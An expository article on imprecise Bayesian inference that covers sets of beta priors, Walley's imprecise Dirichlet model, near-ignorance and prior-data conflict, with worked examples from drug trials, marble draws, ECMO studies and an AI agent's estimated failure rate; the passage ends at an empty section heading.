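# Updating sets of priors with sparse data: imprecise Bayesian models and dilation

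## Sets of priors and how Bayes' rule updates them

In Bayesian statistics, an analyst first states how plausible each possible value of an unknown quantity is, then uses data to revise that statement by a theorem of probability called Bayes' rule. The first statement is the prior distribution and the revised one is the posterior distribution. Given enough data, analysts who began with quite different priors usually end up near the same posterior. Given few data, their posteriors may stay far apart, and the result then depends a good deal on the choice of prior. One response is to keep every prior that seems defensible, update all of them, and report the lowest and highest answers. This approach belongs to a field called imprecise probability. Robust Bayesian analysis, a neighbouring branch of statistics, uses much the same calculations for somewhat different reasons.

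Suppose ten patients take a new drug and four respond. Before the trial, one specialist expected one patient in five to respond, based on an older drug. Another expected one in two, based on work with a related compound. Ten patients are too few to settle who was right. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, point out that the choice of prior is especially debatable when prior knowledge is limited or data are scarce. The choice also affects the answer more when data are scarce.

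### Updating a single prior

Bayes' rule combines the prior with a likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data under each possible value of the unknown quantity. The posterior is the product of the prior and the likelihood at each value, rescaled so that the total is 1. In the drug trial, the unknown is the response rate p. The binomial model assumes that patients respond independently, each with the same chance p, so the likelihood of s responses among n patients is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

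The usual prior to use with it is the beta distribution, a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The posterior is then also a beta distribution, with parameters α + s and β + n − s, so updating requires no integration. Walter (2015), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference with Sets of Conjugate Priors*, interprets α and β as pseudocounts, the numbers of successes and failures in an imaginary earlier sample. But some beliefs don't fit any beta distribution, such as an expert's view that the rate is near either 0.2 or 0.6 and very unlikely to be in between.

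For talking to experts, another pair of parameters is easier to use. The *prior mean*, y₀ = α/(α + β), is the value the expert expects. The *prior strength*, n₀ = α + β, is the number of observations the opinion counts for. A stronger prior is a narrower one, since its variance is y₀(1 − y₀)/(n₀ + 1). After n trials with s successes the strength is n₀ + n, and the mean is

posterior mean = (n₀y₀ + s) / (n₀ + n).

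The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean y₀ and the observed frequency s/n, with weights n₀ and n. It is also the probability that the next trial succeeds.

If each specialist's opinion counts for ten patients, seeing four of ten patients respond moves the first specialist's estimate from 0.20 to (2 + 4)/20 = 0.30 and the second's from 0.50 to (5 + 4)/20 = 0.45. This halves the gap between them. Had 400 of 1,000 patients responded, the estimates would be 0.398 and 0.401, and the specialists would nearly agree. A prior's strength matters as much as its mean. If the first specialist's opinion counted for 90 patients, the same ten observations would move the estimate only from 0.20 to 0.22.

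### From one prior to a set

A *set of priors* contains all the prior distributions an analyst is willing to consider. Many writers call it a credal set, especially when it is closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every weighted average of its distributions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, where each distribution is one member's opinion and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

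For any event, the *lower probability* is the smallest probability that a distribution in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest. (If there is no smallest or largest value, the limit is used.) The upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability that the event does not happen. In a standard example, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Red has lower and upper probability 1/3. Blue and yellow each have lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3. A set of distributions carries more information than the intervals computed from it. Here, every distribution in the set gives blue and yellow probabilities that add up to exactly 2/3, which the intervals for blue and yellow alone do not show.

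Under *generalized Bayes' rule*, the analyst updates every prior in the set by the ordinary rule and keeps all the resulting posteriors. The analyst drops only the priors that gave the observed data zero probability. A prior that gave the data a low probability stays in the set and counts as much as one that gave them a high probability. The *posterior range* of a quantity such as the mean runs from its lowest to its highest value across the updated set, and the width of that range is the *imprecision*.

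The posterior range is easy to compute with beta priors. Suppose the analyst of the drug trial allows every prior mean from 0.2 to 0.5, all at strength 10. The posterior mean then ranges from 0.30 to 0.45, and these endpoints are the two specialists' own answers. If the strength can also vary, say from 5 to 20, four calculations are enough. The posterior mean moves in only one direction as either parameter grows with the other held fixed, so its extremes lie at the corners of the rectangle of parameters. At strengths 5 and 20, the posterior means are 0.33 and 0.27 for a prior mean of 0.2, and 0.43 and 0.47 for a prior mean of 0.5, so the range widens to 0.27 to 0.47. Other models widen the parameter ranges further, including the imprecise Dirichlet model, which lets the prior mean lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

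Whether the set should also include mixtures of beta distributions is a modelling decision, according to Walter and Coolen. Including them does not change the range of posterior means, because a mixture of priors updates to a mixture of their posteriors, and the mean of a mixture lies between the means of its parts. It can greatly change the range of posterior variances, since a mixture of two distributions with distant peaks is wider than either.

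### Posterior ranges and credible intervals

A posterior range is different from a *credible interval*, the interval that Bayesians ordinarily report, though readers often mistake the first for the second. A credible interval contains a stated share of the probability, often 95%, under a single posterior. The drug trial gives both, with the strength set back to 10 and 2.5% of the probability on either side of each credible interval.

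| | 4 of 10 respond | 400 of 1,000 respond |
|---|---|---|
| 95% credible interval, prior mean 0.2 | 0.13 to 0.51 | 0.37 to 0.43 |
| 95% credible interval, prior mean 0.5 | 0.24 to 0.67 | 0.37 to 0.43 |
| Posterior range of the mean | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.398 to 0.401 |

The first two rows show how uncertain a person remains about the response rate after accepting one prior. The last row shows how much the best estimate depends on the choice of prior. With 1,000 patients, the posterior range is only 0.003 wide. Someone who mistook it for a credible interval would think the response rate was known to within a few thousandths, although either specialist would still consider anything from 0.37 to 0.43 plausible. The two widths also shrink at different rates. At a fixed prior strength n₀, the width of the posterior range is the original spread of prior means multiplied by n₀/(n₀ + n), so for large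 samples ten times the data cuts it to about a tenth. The width of a credible interval is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so ten times the data cuts it only to about a third.

An analyst can show both kinds of doubt at once by reporting the union of the credible intervals over the whole set. Walter suggests using highest-density intervals for this, which are the shortest intervals that contain the required probability. For the ten patients, the union of the intervals in the table runs from 0.13 to 0.67, and every posterior in the set gives that range a probability of at least 95%.

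### From Keynes to Walley

The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that some probabilities have no numerical value and that some pairs cannot be ranked. The mathematician I. J. Good brought the idea closer to statistical practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes his view that most subjective probabilities belong "only to some interval of values", and credits him with the image of a black box that contains a person's precise probabilities but outputs only rough comparisons.

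C. A. B. Smith arrived at intervals by considering how people bet. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability, had identified a person's probability for an event with the price at which that person would either buy or sell a bet on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that this assumes anyone unwilling to buy at some price must be happy to sell at it. Smith questioned that assumption in 1961. A cautious person may well decline both sides of a bet, and the gap between their highest buying price and lowest selling price then measures how little they know.

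Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, worked from the 1970s with sets of distributions and required them to be convex. He argued that someone torn between two distributions should not rule out any possible compromise between them, and weighted averages look like compromises. But averaging can lose a judgment that both distributions share. Suppose one expert gives each of two events probability 0.2, another gives each 0.8, and both regard the events as independent. The even average gives each event probability 0.5 but gives both occurring probability 0.34 instead of 0.25, so the events are no longer independent.

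Statisticians had a more practical motive. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes James Berger, the leading advocate of the robust approach, as saying that an answer is good only if it is close to the Bayesian answer under any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data. In 1986 Berger and Berliner studied how far the posterior probability of a set can move when the prior is a base distribution mixed with a limited share of contamination. Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* (1994) defines robust Bayesian analysis as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. Berger also wrote that a good class of priors should be easy to elicit, easy to compute with, large enough to reflect the real uncertainty, and extensible to problems with many unknowns. Sets of beta priors are easy to elicit and compute with, but they are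 arguably too small, since they leave out every opinion that does not have a beta shape.

Peter Walley's book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) gathered much of this into one theory. Walley defines the lower probability of an event as the highest rate at which a person will bet on it, and derives the upper probability from the rate for betting against it. He called the demand that the two be equal the "dogma of precision". His theory doesn't require this, but it does require consistency, which means first of all that no combination of acceptable bets should lose money whatever happens. Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives the example of a game-show contestant who would pay 5,000 euros for one prize and 5,500 for another, both of which depend on the colour of the same ball. The two prizes together are worth at most 10,000 euros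 whichever colour comes up, so a contestant who buys both for 10,500 is certain to lose money.

Walter's 2013 doctoral thesis sets out Walley's theorem that betting prices avoid a sure loss exactly when at least one probability distribution is compatible with them, and are fully consistent exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of distributions. A set of priors therefore always gives consistent prices. Updating each prior separately preserves this consistency, which is Walley's justification for generalized Bayes' rule, a name that also comes from the book. Consistency does not guarantee that data will narrow the interval, and in dilation every possible observation widens it.

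Sets of priors are still used where data are sparse and errors have serious consequences. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) apply them to safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants. They say that robustness is usually measured by the gap between the upper and lower posterior probabilities, and that some ignorance about the prior is tolerable if this gap is small enough.

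### Two readings of a set

The same set of priors, with the same posterior range, can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, a single correct prior exists, perhaps in an expert's head, and questioning has only narrowed it down to a set of candidates. The posterior range is then a sensitivity check. In the second, the evidence supports no single prior, and the set as a whole fully describes an indeterminate belief. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, called these the "black box" and "permissibility" readings, and complained that Bayesians kept mistaking the second for the first. Levi reserved "imprecision" for the black-box case, but most later writers use it for both.

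The two readings judge the urn bets differently. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse, so no single distribution supports both. On the black-box reading, such a person has made a mistake, because one distribution is right and should govern both choices. On Levi's reading, several distributions are permissible, and a person need not use the same one for two separate choices. There are several competing accounts of how to choose with a set of distributions. Levi held that even a reasoner with unlimited powers of calculation and perfect self-knowledge should sometimes decline to give a single number, because the evidence does not warrant one.

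A strict Bayesian who accepts the black-box reading would naturally assign weights to the candidate priors and average them. If the two specialists in the drug trial get equal weight, Bayes' rule then raises the weight on the second specialist's prior to 63%, because four responses in ten were more likely under that prior. The posterior mean is 0.39, a single number instead of a range. To someone who holds the other reading, the equal weighting is another number without evidence behind it, and 0.39 looks more definite than anything the specialists or the patients supplied.

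The readings also call for different ways of building the set. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, observes that every prior must be believable in a sensitivity analysis, whereas on the collective reading only the set as a whole must be: "a reasonable class of priors and not a class of reasonable priors". If a correct prior exists, a longer interview with the expert may narrow a wide range without new data, but if the belief itself is indeterminate, the interview can only describe it more carefully, and narrowing the range takes more evidence.

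### An AI agent and twenty trials

The same model applies to an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Suppose a developer asks several experts for the chance that the agent causes a harmful failure in a single trial, and their answers range from 1% to 5%. They also disagree about whether their opinions should carry as much weight as 10 trials, 100 trials, or something in between. The set of priors then contains every beta distribution with a prior mean between 0.01 and 0.05 and a prior strength between 10 and 100. In pseudocounts, these priors range from 0.1 failures in 10 imaginary trials to 5 failures in 100.

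The developer then runs 20 independent trials, each with the same chance of failure, and records every failure. If s of the trials end in a harmful failure, a prior with mean y₀ and strength n₀ gives the posterior mean (n₀y₀ + s)/(n₀ + 20). The expert's opinion has a third of the weight in that average at strength 10 and five sixths at strength 100.

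## The imprecise beta and Dirichlet models for near-ignorance

The experts who assessed the AI agent agreed that its failure rate was between 1% and 5%. For a new kind of system, or a bag of marbles that nobody has looked into, there may be no such agreement. An analyst who responds by starting with every possible prior never learns anything from the data. Peter Walley proposed a smaller set of priors. Before any data, it gives a range of 0 to 1 for the probability of the next outcome, and this range narrows as data come in.

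### Why total ignorance cannot learn

For a coin of unknown bias, the set of all probability distributions over sequences of tosses includes some very odd ones. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes one that gives heads a probability of one half on the first toss but, if that toss lands heads, almost no chance on the second. For any record of tosses and any probability, some distribution in the set assigns that probability to heads on the next toss. The posterior range for heads is therefore still 0 to 1 after a thousand tosses. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Walley knew of it in 1991 and was not much troubled, because complete ignorance is a trivial state of mind and a trivial model seemed to suit it.

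Excluding the odd distributions is not enough to make the set's range of estimates narrow with data. Suppose the set contains all beta priors, with any mean and any strength. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, a prior with mean 0.9 and strength 39,000 still gives heads a probability of 0.89. A stronger prior would move even less, and the set has no strongest prior. The set's probabilities for heads therefore still range from 0 to 1 after any number of tosses, even though the estimate from each prior approaches the true chance in the long run.

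The set of priors needs a ceiling on prior strength. Excluding extreme prior means instead does not work, as Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. If the prior means run from 0.1 to 0.9 and the strength is unlimited, the posterior range still covers everything between 0.1 and 0.9, whatever the data. Vallinder then suggests keeping the beta parameters α and β within a fixed factor of each other, but this also bounds only the prior mean, so it fails by the same theorem.

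How serious the problem is depends on why someone wanted a set of priors. Vallinder criticizes the view, associated with the philosopher James Joyce, that the set should contain every prior compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence arrives, that includes nearly every prior, so Vallinder concludes that the probability of almost any claim would stay at 0 to 1 until the evidence logically settled the matter. Joyce accepts inertia in the coin example because he thinks a person who knows nothing about the bias also has no view on how tosses should change their mind. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, rejects the starting point and argues that spreading belief over the whole range from 0 to 1 blocks learning in some cases and conflicts with plausible comparisons of confidence. Bradley's answer, that complete ignorance hardly ever occurs, seems the most useful in practice.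 Someone who knows that the data are tosses of a single coin, and that their order doesn't matter, already knows enough to learn from them.

### Fixing the prior strength

Walley's remedy allows every prior mean but only one prior strength. The version for two outcomes, the *imprecise beta model*, appeared in the 1991 book. *Inferences from Multinomial Data* (Walley, 1996) extended it to any number of outcomes as the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, named after the Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the beta. Walley writes s for the fixed prior strength, so k denotes the number of successes from here on.

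The bounds come straight from the earlier formula for the posterior mean, which in this notation is (s·y₀ + k)/(s + n). The prior mean y₀ may be any number strictly between 0 and 1. As y₀ approaches 0, the formula approaches the lower probability of success on the next trial, and as y₀ approaches 1 it approaches the upper:

lower probability = k / (n + s), upper probability = (k + s) / (n + s).

Before any data, n and k are both 0 and the range is 0 to 1. A set of priors expresses *near-ignorance* if its range starts this way but can still narrow with data. The width of the range is s/(n + s). The number of successes, k, cancels, so the imprecision depends only on s and the number of observations, n.

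Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, interprets s in two ways. It is the number of imaginary observations, all counted as failures in the lower bound and as successes in the upper bound. It is also the number of real observations needed to halve the initial width. With s = 2, two trials cut the width from 1 to 0.5, and 18 trials cut it to 0.1. The observed frequency k/n always lies between the bounds, and both approach it as n grows.

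A model can express near-ignorance about the next outcome and still constrain the probabilities of other events. Bradley points out that if the order of tosses doesn't matter, no beta prior can give more than 1/2 to the event of one head and one tail in the next two tosses. Fixing the strength s lowers that limit. At s = 2 it is 1/3, so the model gives a probability of at least 2/3 to two matching tosses before anyone has tossed the coin.

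### A bag of marbles

Walley's leading example is a closed bag of coloured marbles. Nobody knows which colours it holds or in what proportions. Six draws give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red, and the question is how probable red is on the next draw.

Here n = 6 and k = 1. With s = 2, the lower probability of red is 1/8 = 0.125 and the upper is 3/8 = 0.375. With s = 1, the range is 1/7 to 2/7, or 0.143 to 0.286. Lee, who recomputed Walley's examples in R, also gives credible intervals for the proportion of red marbles in the bag. For s = 2, the interval from 0.003 to 0.659 has a probability of at least 95% under every posterior in the set. Most of the uncertainty about this bag therefore comes from having drawn only six marbles rather than from the choice of prior mean.

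### Zero failures in 20 trials

If no expert will give a range for the AI agent's failure rate, and none of the developer's 20 trials ends in a harmful failure, then k = 0 and n = 20. The probability of failure on the next trial ranges from 0 to 2/22 = 0.091 for s = 2, and from 0 to 1/21 = 0.048 for s = 1.

An analyst who has no information and wants a single prior would often use the Jeffreys prior, which for two outcomes is a beta distribution with α = β = 1/2. The resulting posterior mean is 0.5/21 ≈ 0.024, which lies inside both ranges because the Jeffreys prior has strength 1 and belongs to the set for s = 1.

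The frequentist rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials, gives a larger number, 3/20 = 0.15, because it approximates a 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate itself, while the range of 0 to 0.048 is for the rate's expected value. The exact limit is 0.139, the failure rate p at which the chance of 20 trials without a failure, (1 − p)²⁰, falls to 5%. For s = 1, the most pessimistic posterior in the set gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.139, which is exactly the frequentist limit. For s = 2, the corresponding value is 0.207.

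The upper bound falls slowly as trials without a failure accumulate, reaching 1% after 99 trials at s = 1 and 198 at s = 2. A narrow range for the probability of an event on the next trial doesn't guarantee a narrow range for other questions about the rate. Bernard considers 100 trials with no events and asks whether the true rate exceeds one in a thousand. With s = 1, the probability of an event on the next trial lies between 0 and 0.01, but the probability that the rate exceeds one in a thousand lies anywhere from 0 to 0.905. A hundred trials are too few to distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a million, so the answer comes almost entirely from the prior. Bernard uses this example to argue against the common claim that all reasonable priors agree once the sample is large.

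### Two treatments for newborn babies

Walley's second example uses medical trials on newborn babies with cardiorespiratory failure. The trials compared conventional therapy with extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Walley asked which treatment was more effective and when the doctors should stop assigning babies to treatments at random.

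The beta parameters in Lee's recomputation correspond to 9 survivors among 9 babies on ECMO and 6 among 10 on conventional therapy. Lee gives each group its own imprecise beta model with s = 2. The expected survival rate then ranges from 9/11 to 1 for ECMO and from 6/12 to 8/12 for conventional therapy. The difference is smallest when ECMO has its lowest value and conventional therapy its highest, at 0.82 − 0.67 = 0.15. It is largest in the opposite case, at 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. So every pair of priors in the model gives ECMO a higher expected survival rate, by between 15 and 50 percentage points.

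The same parameters give a probability of at least 0.82 that ECMO has the higher survival rate. According to Bernard, Walley suggested s = 1 for each group in these trials, which raises the lower probability to 0.946. The remaining 0.054 is exactly the one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, the standard frequentist test for small tables like this one. Bernard shows that this agreement is general. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher would narrowly fail to reject the hypothesis that ECMO is no better, even though the data favour ECMO under every prior in the set.

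A doctor who cared only about the next baby's survival would choose ECMO under any of these priors. Continuing random assignment would therefore need another justification, such as the value of firmer evidence to babies born later. The preference for ECMO is fairly robust to the choice of s, since the range for the difference in survival would not reach zero until s rose to about 3.7 in each group, but it rests on only 19 babies.

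### Grouping outcomes into categories

In the marble example, an analyst could record the colours as red, blue, green and other, or simply as red and not red. Walley argued that the probability of red should not depend on this choice, a requirement known as the *representation invariance principle*. The usual single priors for ignorance violate it. Lee's figures, based on the same six draws, show how much the probability of red changes under these priors. The category names below are illustrative.

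| Categories | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | Dirichlet model, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, green, other | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| Red, not red | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.125 to 0.375 |
| Light red, dark red, not red | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.125 to 0.375 |

The uniform prior adds one imaginary observation to every category, and the Jeffreys prior adds half of one. Splitting red into two shades therefore doubles the number of imaginary red observations, even though the contents of the bag haven't changed.

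The Dirichlet model avoids this because when an analyst merges categories, their pseudocounts add up just as their observed counts do, so the total prior strength remains s. The set of priors contains every way of dividing s among the categories, so merging some of them produces every way of dividing s among fewer categories. Red can receive anything from almost none of s to almost all of it, however finely the analyst divides the other colours. This works only if s stays the same when the number of categories changes. Setting s equal to the number of categories, as the uniform prior does, would bring the problem back.

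Bradley connects the principle to an old puzzle about a factory that makes cubic boxes with sides of up to 2 metres. If all side lengths seem equally likely, the next box has a probability of 1/2 of having sides shorter than 1 metre. But if all face areas up to 4 square metres seem equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Bradley uses a theorem by Gert de Cooman and colleagues to show that no single probability distribution can be unaffected by the labelling and merging of categories in the way the puzzle requires, but that the imprecise Dirichlet model can. Before any boxes arrive, the model gives a probability interval of 0 to 1 under both descriptions, which is consistent but not very informative.

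### How large should s be?

The most obvious objection to the model is that it replaces an arbitrary prior with an arbitrary number, s. This objection is strongest when there are few data and no events. With k = 0, the upper bound is s/(n + s), so for the AI agent, raising s from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the bound.

Statisticians have mostly defended setting s to 1 or 2 by asking which other methods' answers the model's range should cover. Suppose a process succeeds 8 times in 10, and a researcher tests whether its success rate is at most one half. Bernard shows that the p-value can range from 0.011 to 0.055, depending on whether the researcher planned to stop after ten trials, eight successes or two failures, and on whether results exactly as extreme as the observed one count against the hypothesis. With s = 1, the imprecise beta model gives the hypothesis the same range of posterior probabilities.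 A smaller s would leave some of these p-values outside the range.

The case for s = 1 is weaker when there are many categories. In *Analysis of Local or Asymmetric Dependencies in Contingency Tables*, Bernard chooses s = 2, partly because of results on estimating a mean without assuming a particular distribution for the data. For the set of priors to include the uniform prior, s would have to be at least the number of categories. Bernard considers that too large, because the uniform prior itself behaves badly when there are many categories. In lectures from 2006, Bernard describes the choice of s as unsettled.

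Bradley instead defends treating s as a measure of how much risk of error a person will accept in order to learn quickly. One can work backwards from a judgment about evidence to a limit on s. For example, someone who thinks that ten successes in ten trials should justify a lower probability of at least 0.8 needs 10/(10 + s) to be at least 0.8, so s can be at most 2.5. This makes s easier to discuss but not objective, since two careful people may want different amounts of evidence. Vallinder would add that any limit on s goes beyond what the evidence alone requires, and that people who adopted sets of priors to avoid this should admit it. This seems right, but it counts much less against an analyst who reports the answers for both s = 1 and s = 2 than against the strict rule that the evidence alone must determine the set.

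Philosophers have also sought remedies for inertia that do not single out a value of s. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, constrains the set as a whole rather than each member separately. Bradley replies that in the coin example an upper limit on the strength of each prior is enough. Hibshman and Weninger (2021), in *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing*, add sets of distributions over the set of priors, then further sets over those. They conjecture, with support from simulations, that the highest levels converge to a uniform distribution over the original set, and they recommend this distribution as a natural prior for testing hypotheses. Using it would remove the inertia but would also return the analyst to a single prior.

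An analyst need not fix the strength at one value. Other models let it vary, and some of them widen the range when data contradict the experts.

### Outcomes that nobody has seen yet

If no failure has occurred, the lower bound k/(n + s) is zero, whether after 20 trials or 20 million. The data are compatible with a failure rate arbitrarily close to zero, and near-ignorance provides no other reason to exclude such a rate. Critics find the zero bound odd, particularly for failures that everyone believes to be possible, but anyone who has a reason to exclude rates near zero is not near-ignorant and should use a narrower set, like the experts' range of 1% to 5%. For safety purposes, the upper bound usually matters more.

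The first event then has a large effect. If the agent fails on trial 21, the range for s = 2 moves from [0, 0.091] to [0.043, 0.130]. The effect is greatest when the first observation is the event. After one red marble, the lower probability that the next is also red is 1/(1 + s), which is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2. Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, list this among the model's faults, since a single marble seems too little evidence for such a high lower probability.

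They also object to how the model handles unknown categories. Walley's method lets an analyst begin without a list of possible colours. Most people would expect a new colour much more strongly after drawing six marbles of different colours than after drawing six blue ones. The Dirichlet model with s = 2, however, gives a new colour a probability between 0 and 0.25 in both cases. It also gives the same range to one particular unseen colour, such as purple, as to all unseen colours together.

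Coolen and Augustin's alternative, *nonparametric predictive inference*, uses no prior and no s. They represent the unknown process as an arrow spun on a wheel, where each colour occupies a single segment of unknown size. The n observations are lines that cut the wheel into n slices, and the next observation is equally likely to fall in any slice. Lines of the same colour must lie next to each other. A slice between two blue lines must be blue, while a slice between a blue line and a green line could be either colour or one not yet seen.

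In the marble example the wheel has six slices. Red has only one line, so the two slices next to it might belong to red but neither has to, and red's probability ranges from 0 to 2/6. Blue has three lines with two slices between them, so its probability ranges from 2/6 to 4/6. If all six marbles had been blue, the probability that the next marble has a new colour would be at most 1/6. If all six had been different colours, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, though the probability of purple alone would still be at most 1/6. For the agent with no failures in 20 trials, the method gives a range of 0 to 1/20, almost the same as the beta model with s = 1.

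This method gives up representation invariance. Suppose four draws give red, yellow, blue and white, and the question is whether the next marble will be red or yellow. The range is 0 to 1 if the analyst records four separate colours, but 1/4 to 3/4 if the analyst records two marbles as "red or yellow" and two as "other". Coolen and Augustin accept this, and argue that a more detailed record needs more data to support equally precise conclusions. Their method also depends heavily on the assumption that each colour has just one segment of an imaginary wheel. No observation could check this assumption, and without it every range would be 0 to 1.

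The Dirichlet model can answer more kinds of question than the wheel method, including questions about the underlying proportions, and it can incorporate any available expert opinion. The wheel method, as first published, predicts only the next observation. Coolen and Augustin (2007) extended it to categories with sub-categories in *Multinomial nonparametric predictive inference with sub-categories*, so that an analyst can draw consistent conclusions at several levels of detail.

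Lawrence, Murph and colleagues (2024) propose an alternative in *A New Method for Multinomial Inference Using Dempster-Shafer Theory*. Dempster-Shafer theory can assign probability to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. Their model keeps Walley's principle, giving the same answers however the analyst splits or merges categories. They criticise the Dirichlet model for its treatment of exact hypotheses. Every prior in Walley's set spreads its probability smoothly over the possible rates, so any single value, including a failure rate of exactly zero, has lower and upper probability zero before and after the data. A developer who thinks a certain failure may be impossible therefore cannot express that belief in Walley's model, and no number of successful trials will raise the probability that the failure is impossible.

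## Sets of priors that widen when data contradict the experts

Near-ignorance suits an analyst who has no expert opinion. When there is an opinion, the data may contradict it. Statisticians call this *prior-data conflict* when the observed data are very surprising under the prior. With only twenty observations, it is often unclear whether the experts were wrong, the data were badly collected, or something unlikely happened. A careful analyst should then be less certain than if the data had confirmed the prior. Updating a single beta prior often doesn't produce this extra uncertainty, and neither does updating a set of beta priors that all have the same strength.

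### How averaging hides a conflict

*Bayesian Nonparametric System Reliability using Sets of Priors* (Walter, Aslett and Coolen, 2016) gives an example from component testing. An engineer expects 75% of components to be working at a certain time, and this opinion has a strength equivalent to 8 observations. If 12 of 16 tested components are working, the posterior mean stays at 0.75 and the strength rises to 24. If none of the 16 is working, which had a probability of about 1 in 14,000 under the engineer's prior, the posterior mean falls to 0.25 but the strength still rises to 24.

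The two posteriors have the same standard deviation, 0.087, down from 0.144 before the test. A surprising result therefore makes the engineer more certain, by exactly as much as a confirming one does. Neither the engineer's prior nor the test gives much support to the new estimate of 0.25. The engineer expected 0.75, and if the true rate were 0.25, a test of 16 components would find none working only 1% of the time.

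The same thing happens with many other *conjugate* priors, which are priors whose posterior belongs to the same family. Updating them usually averages a prior value with a value from the data. *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) describes a component that an expert expects to last 9 weeks on average, and gives this opinion the weight of two observations. Two components then fail after 1 and 2 weeks. The expected lifetime drops to 6.4 weeks, and the standard deviation of the underlying parameter falls by more than half. An expert who had expected 7 weeks and then saw failures after 6 and 7 weeks would have almost the same posterior.

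A set of priors with a single fixed strength n₀ has the same fault. The width of its posterior range depends on the number of trials but not on their results. Walter and Augustin (2009), in *Imprecision and prior-data conflict in generalized Bayesian inference*, showed that this affects a wide class of models, including the imprecise Dirichlet model when an analyst narrows it with expert opinion. (The near-ignorance version escapes the problem, since no observed frequency can contradict a set whose prior means run from 0 to 1.)

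For the AI agent, the experts' prior means run from 0.01 to 0.05. If every prior has strength 100, the posterior range after 20 trials is 0.033 wide whatever the outcomes. Even if all 20 trials ended in a harmful failure, the range would be 0.175 to 0.208, and a reader who saw only that narrow interval would have no hint that the experts had been badly wrong.

### Letting the strength vary

Walter and Augustin's remedy is to let the prior mean and the prior strength each vary within its own interval. Walley did this for the beta model in 1991, and Walter and Augustin extended it to the wider class. The priors fill a rectangle on a chart with strength on one axis and mean on the other, so this is called a rectangular set. The AI agent's set, with strengths from 10 to 100, is rectangular.

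If the observed frequency lies within the range of prior means, the strongest priors determine both ends of the posterior range, because the means of the weaker priors move closer to the observed frequency. If the frequency lies above the range of prior means, a strong prior still determines the lower end because its mean moves little, but the weakest prior determines the upper end because its mean moves furthest. The gap between these two posterior means grows as the frequency gets further above the range of prior means.

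Let y₁ and y₂ be the lowest and highest prior means, and n₁ and n₂ the lowest and highest strengths. Let d be the distance from the observed frequency to the nearest prior mean in the range, so that d is zero if the frequency falls inside it. After n trials,

width = n₂(y₂ − y₁)/(n₂ + n) + d · n(n₂ − n₁)/[(n₁ + n)(n₂ + n)].

The first term is the width the set would have if every prior had the highest strength, and it shrinks steadily as data accumulate. The second term is the extra width due to conflict. A prior mean at distance d from the observed frequency moves towards it by d · n/(n₀ + n), and the second term is the difference between this movement at the lowest strength and at the highest. It is proportional to d and is zero if the two strengths are equal.

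The 20 trials of the AI agent give these results:

| Harmful failures in 20 trials | Strength from 10 to 100 | Width | Strength fixed at 100 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003 to 0.042 | 0.038 | 0.008 to 0.042 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.017 to 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.017 to 0.050 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.025 to 0.083 | 0.058 | 0.025 to 0.058 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.042 to 0.150 | 0.108 | 0.042 to 0.075 | 0.033 |

One failure in 20 is a frequency of 0.05, which is just inside the experts' range, so there is no conflict and the width of the range falls from 0.04 to 0.033. Four failures give a frequency of 0.20, which is 0.15 above the highest prior mean. The first term is still 0.033, but the second adds 0.075, so the width rises to 0.108, more than twice what it was before the trials. In dilation every possible result widens the interval, whereas here zero or one failure narrows it and only a surprising number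 of failures widens it.

For a given discrepancy d, the conflict term grows with the number of trials n until n = √(n₁n₂), then shrinks. For the agent, this peak is at about 32 trials, so the developer's 20 trials are close to the point where a conflict has the most effect. The term is small at first because even the weak priors have hardly moved, and it shrinks later because the strong priors have moved nearly as far as the weak ones. If 200 of 1,000 trials ended in failure, the range would be 0.183 to 0.199.

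After four failures, the wider range still stops at 0.15, below the observed frequency of 0.20. Each prior in the set is averaged with the data, just as a single prior would be, so each posterior mean lies between that prior's mean and the observed frequency. The set shows only how much this average depends on the prior's strength, so 0.15 isn't a worst case for someone who thinks the experts may have been completely wrong.

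### What counts as a conflict

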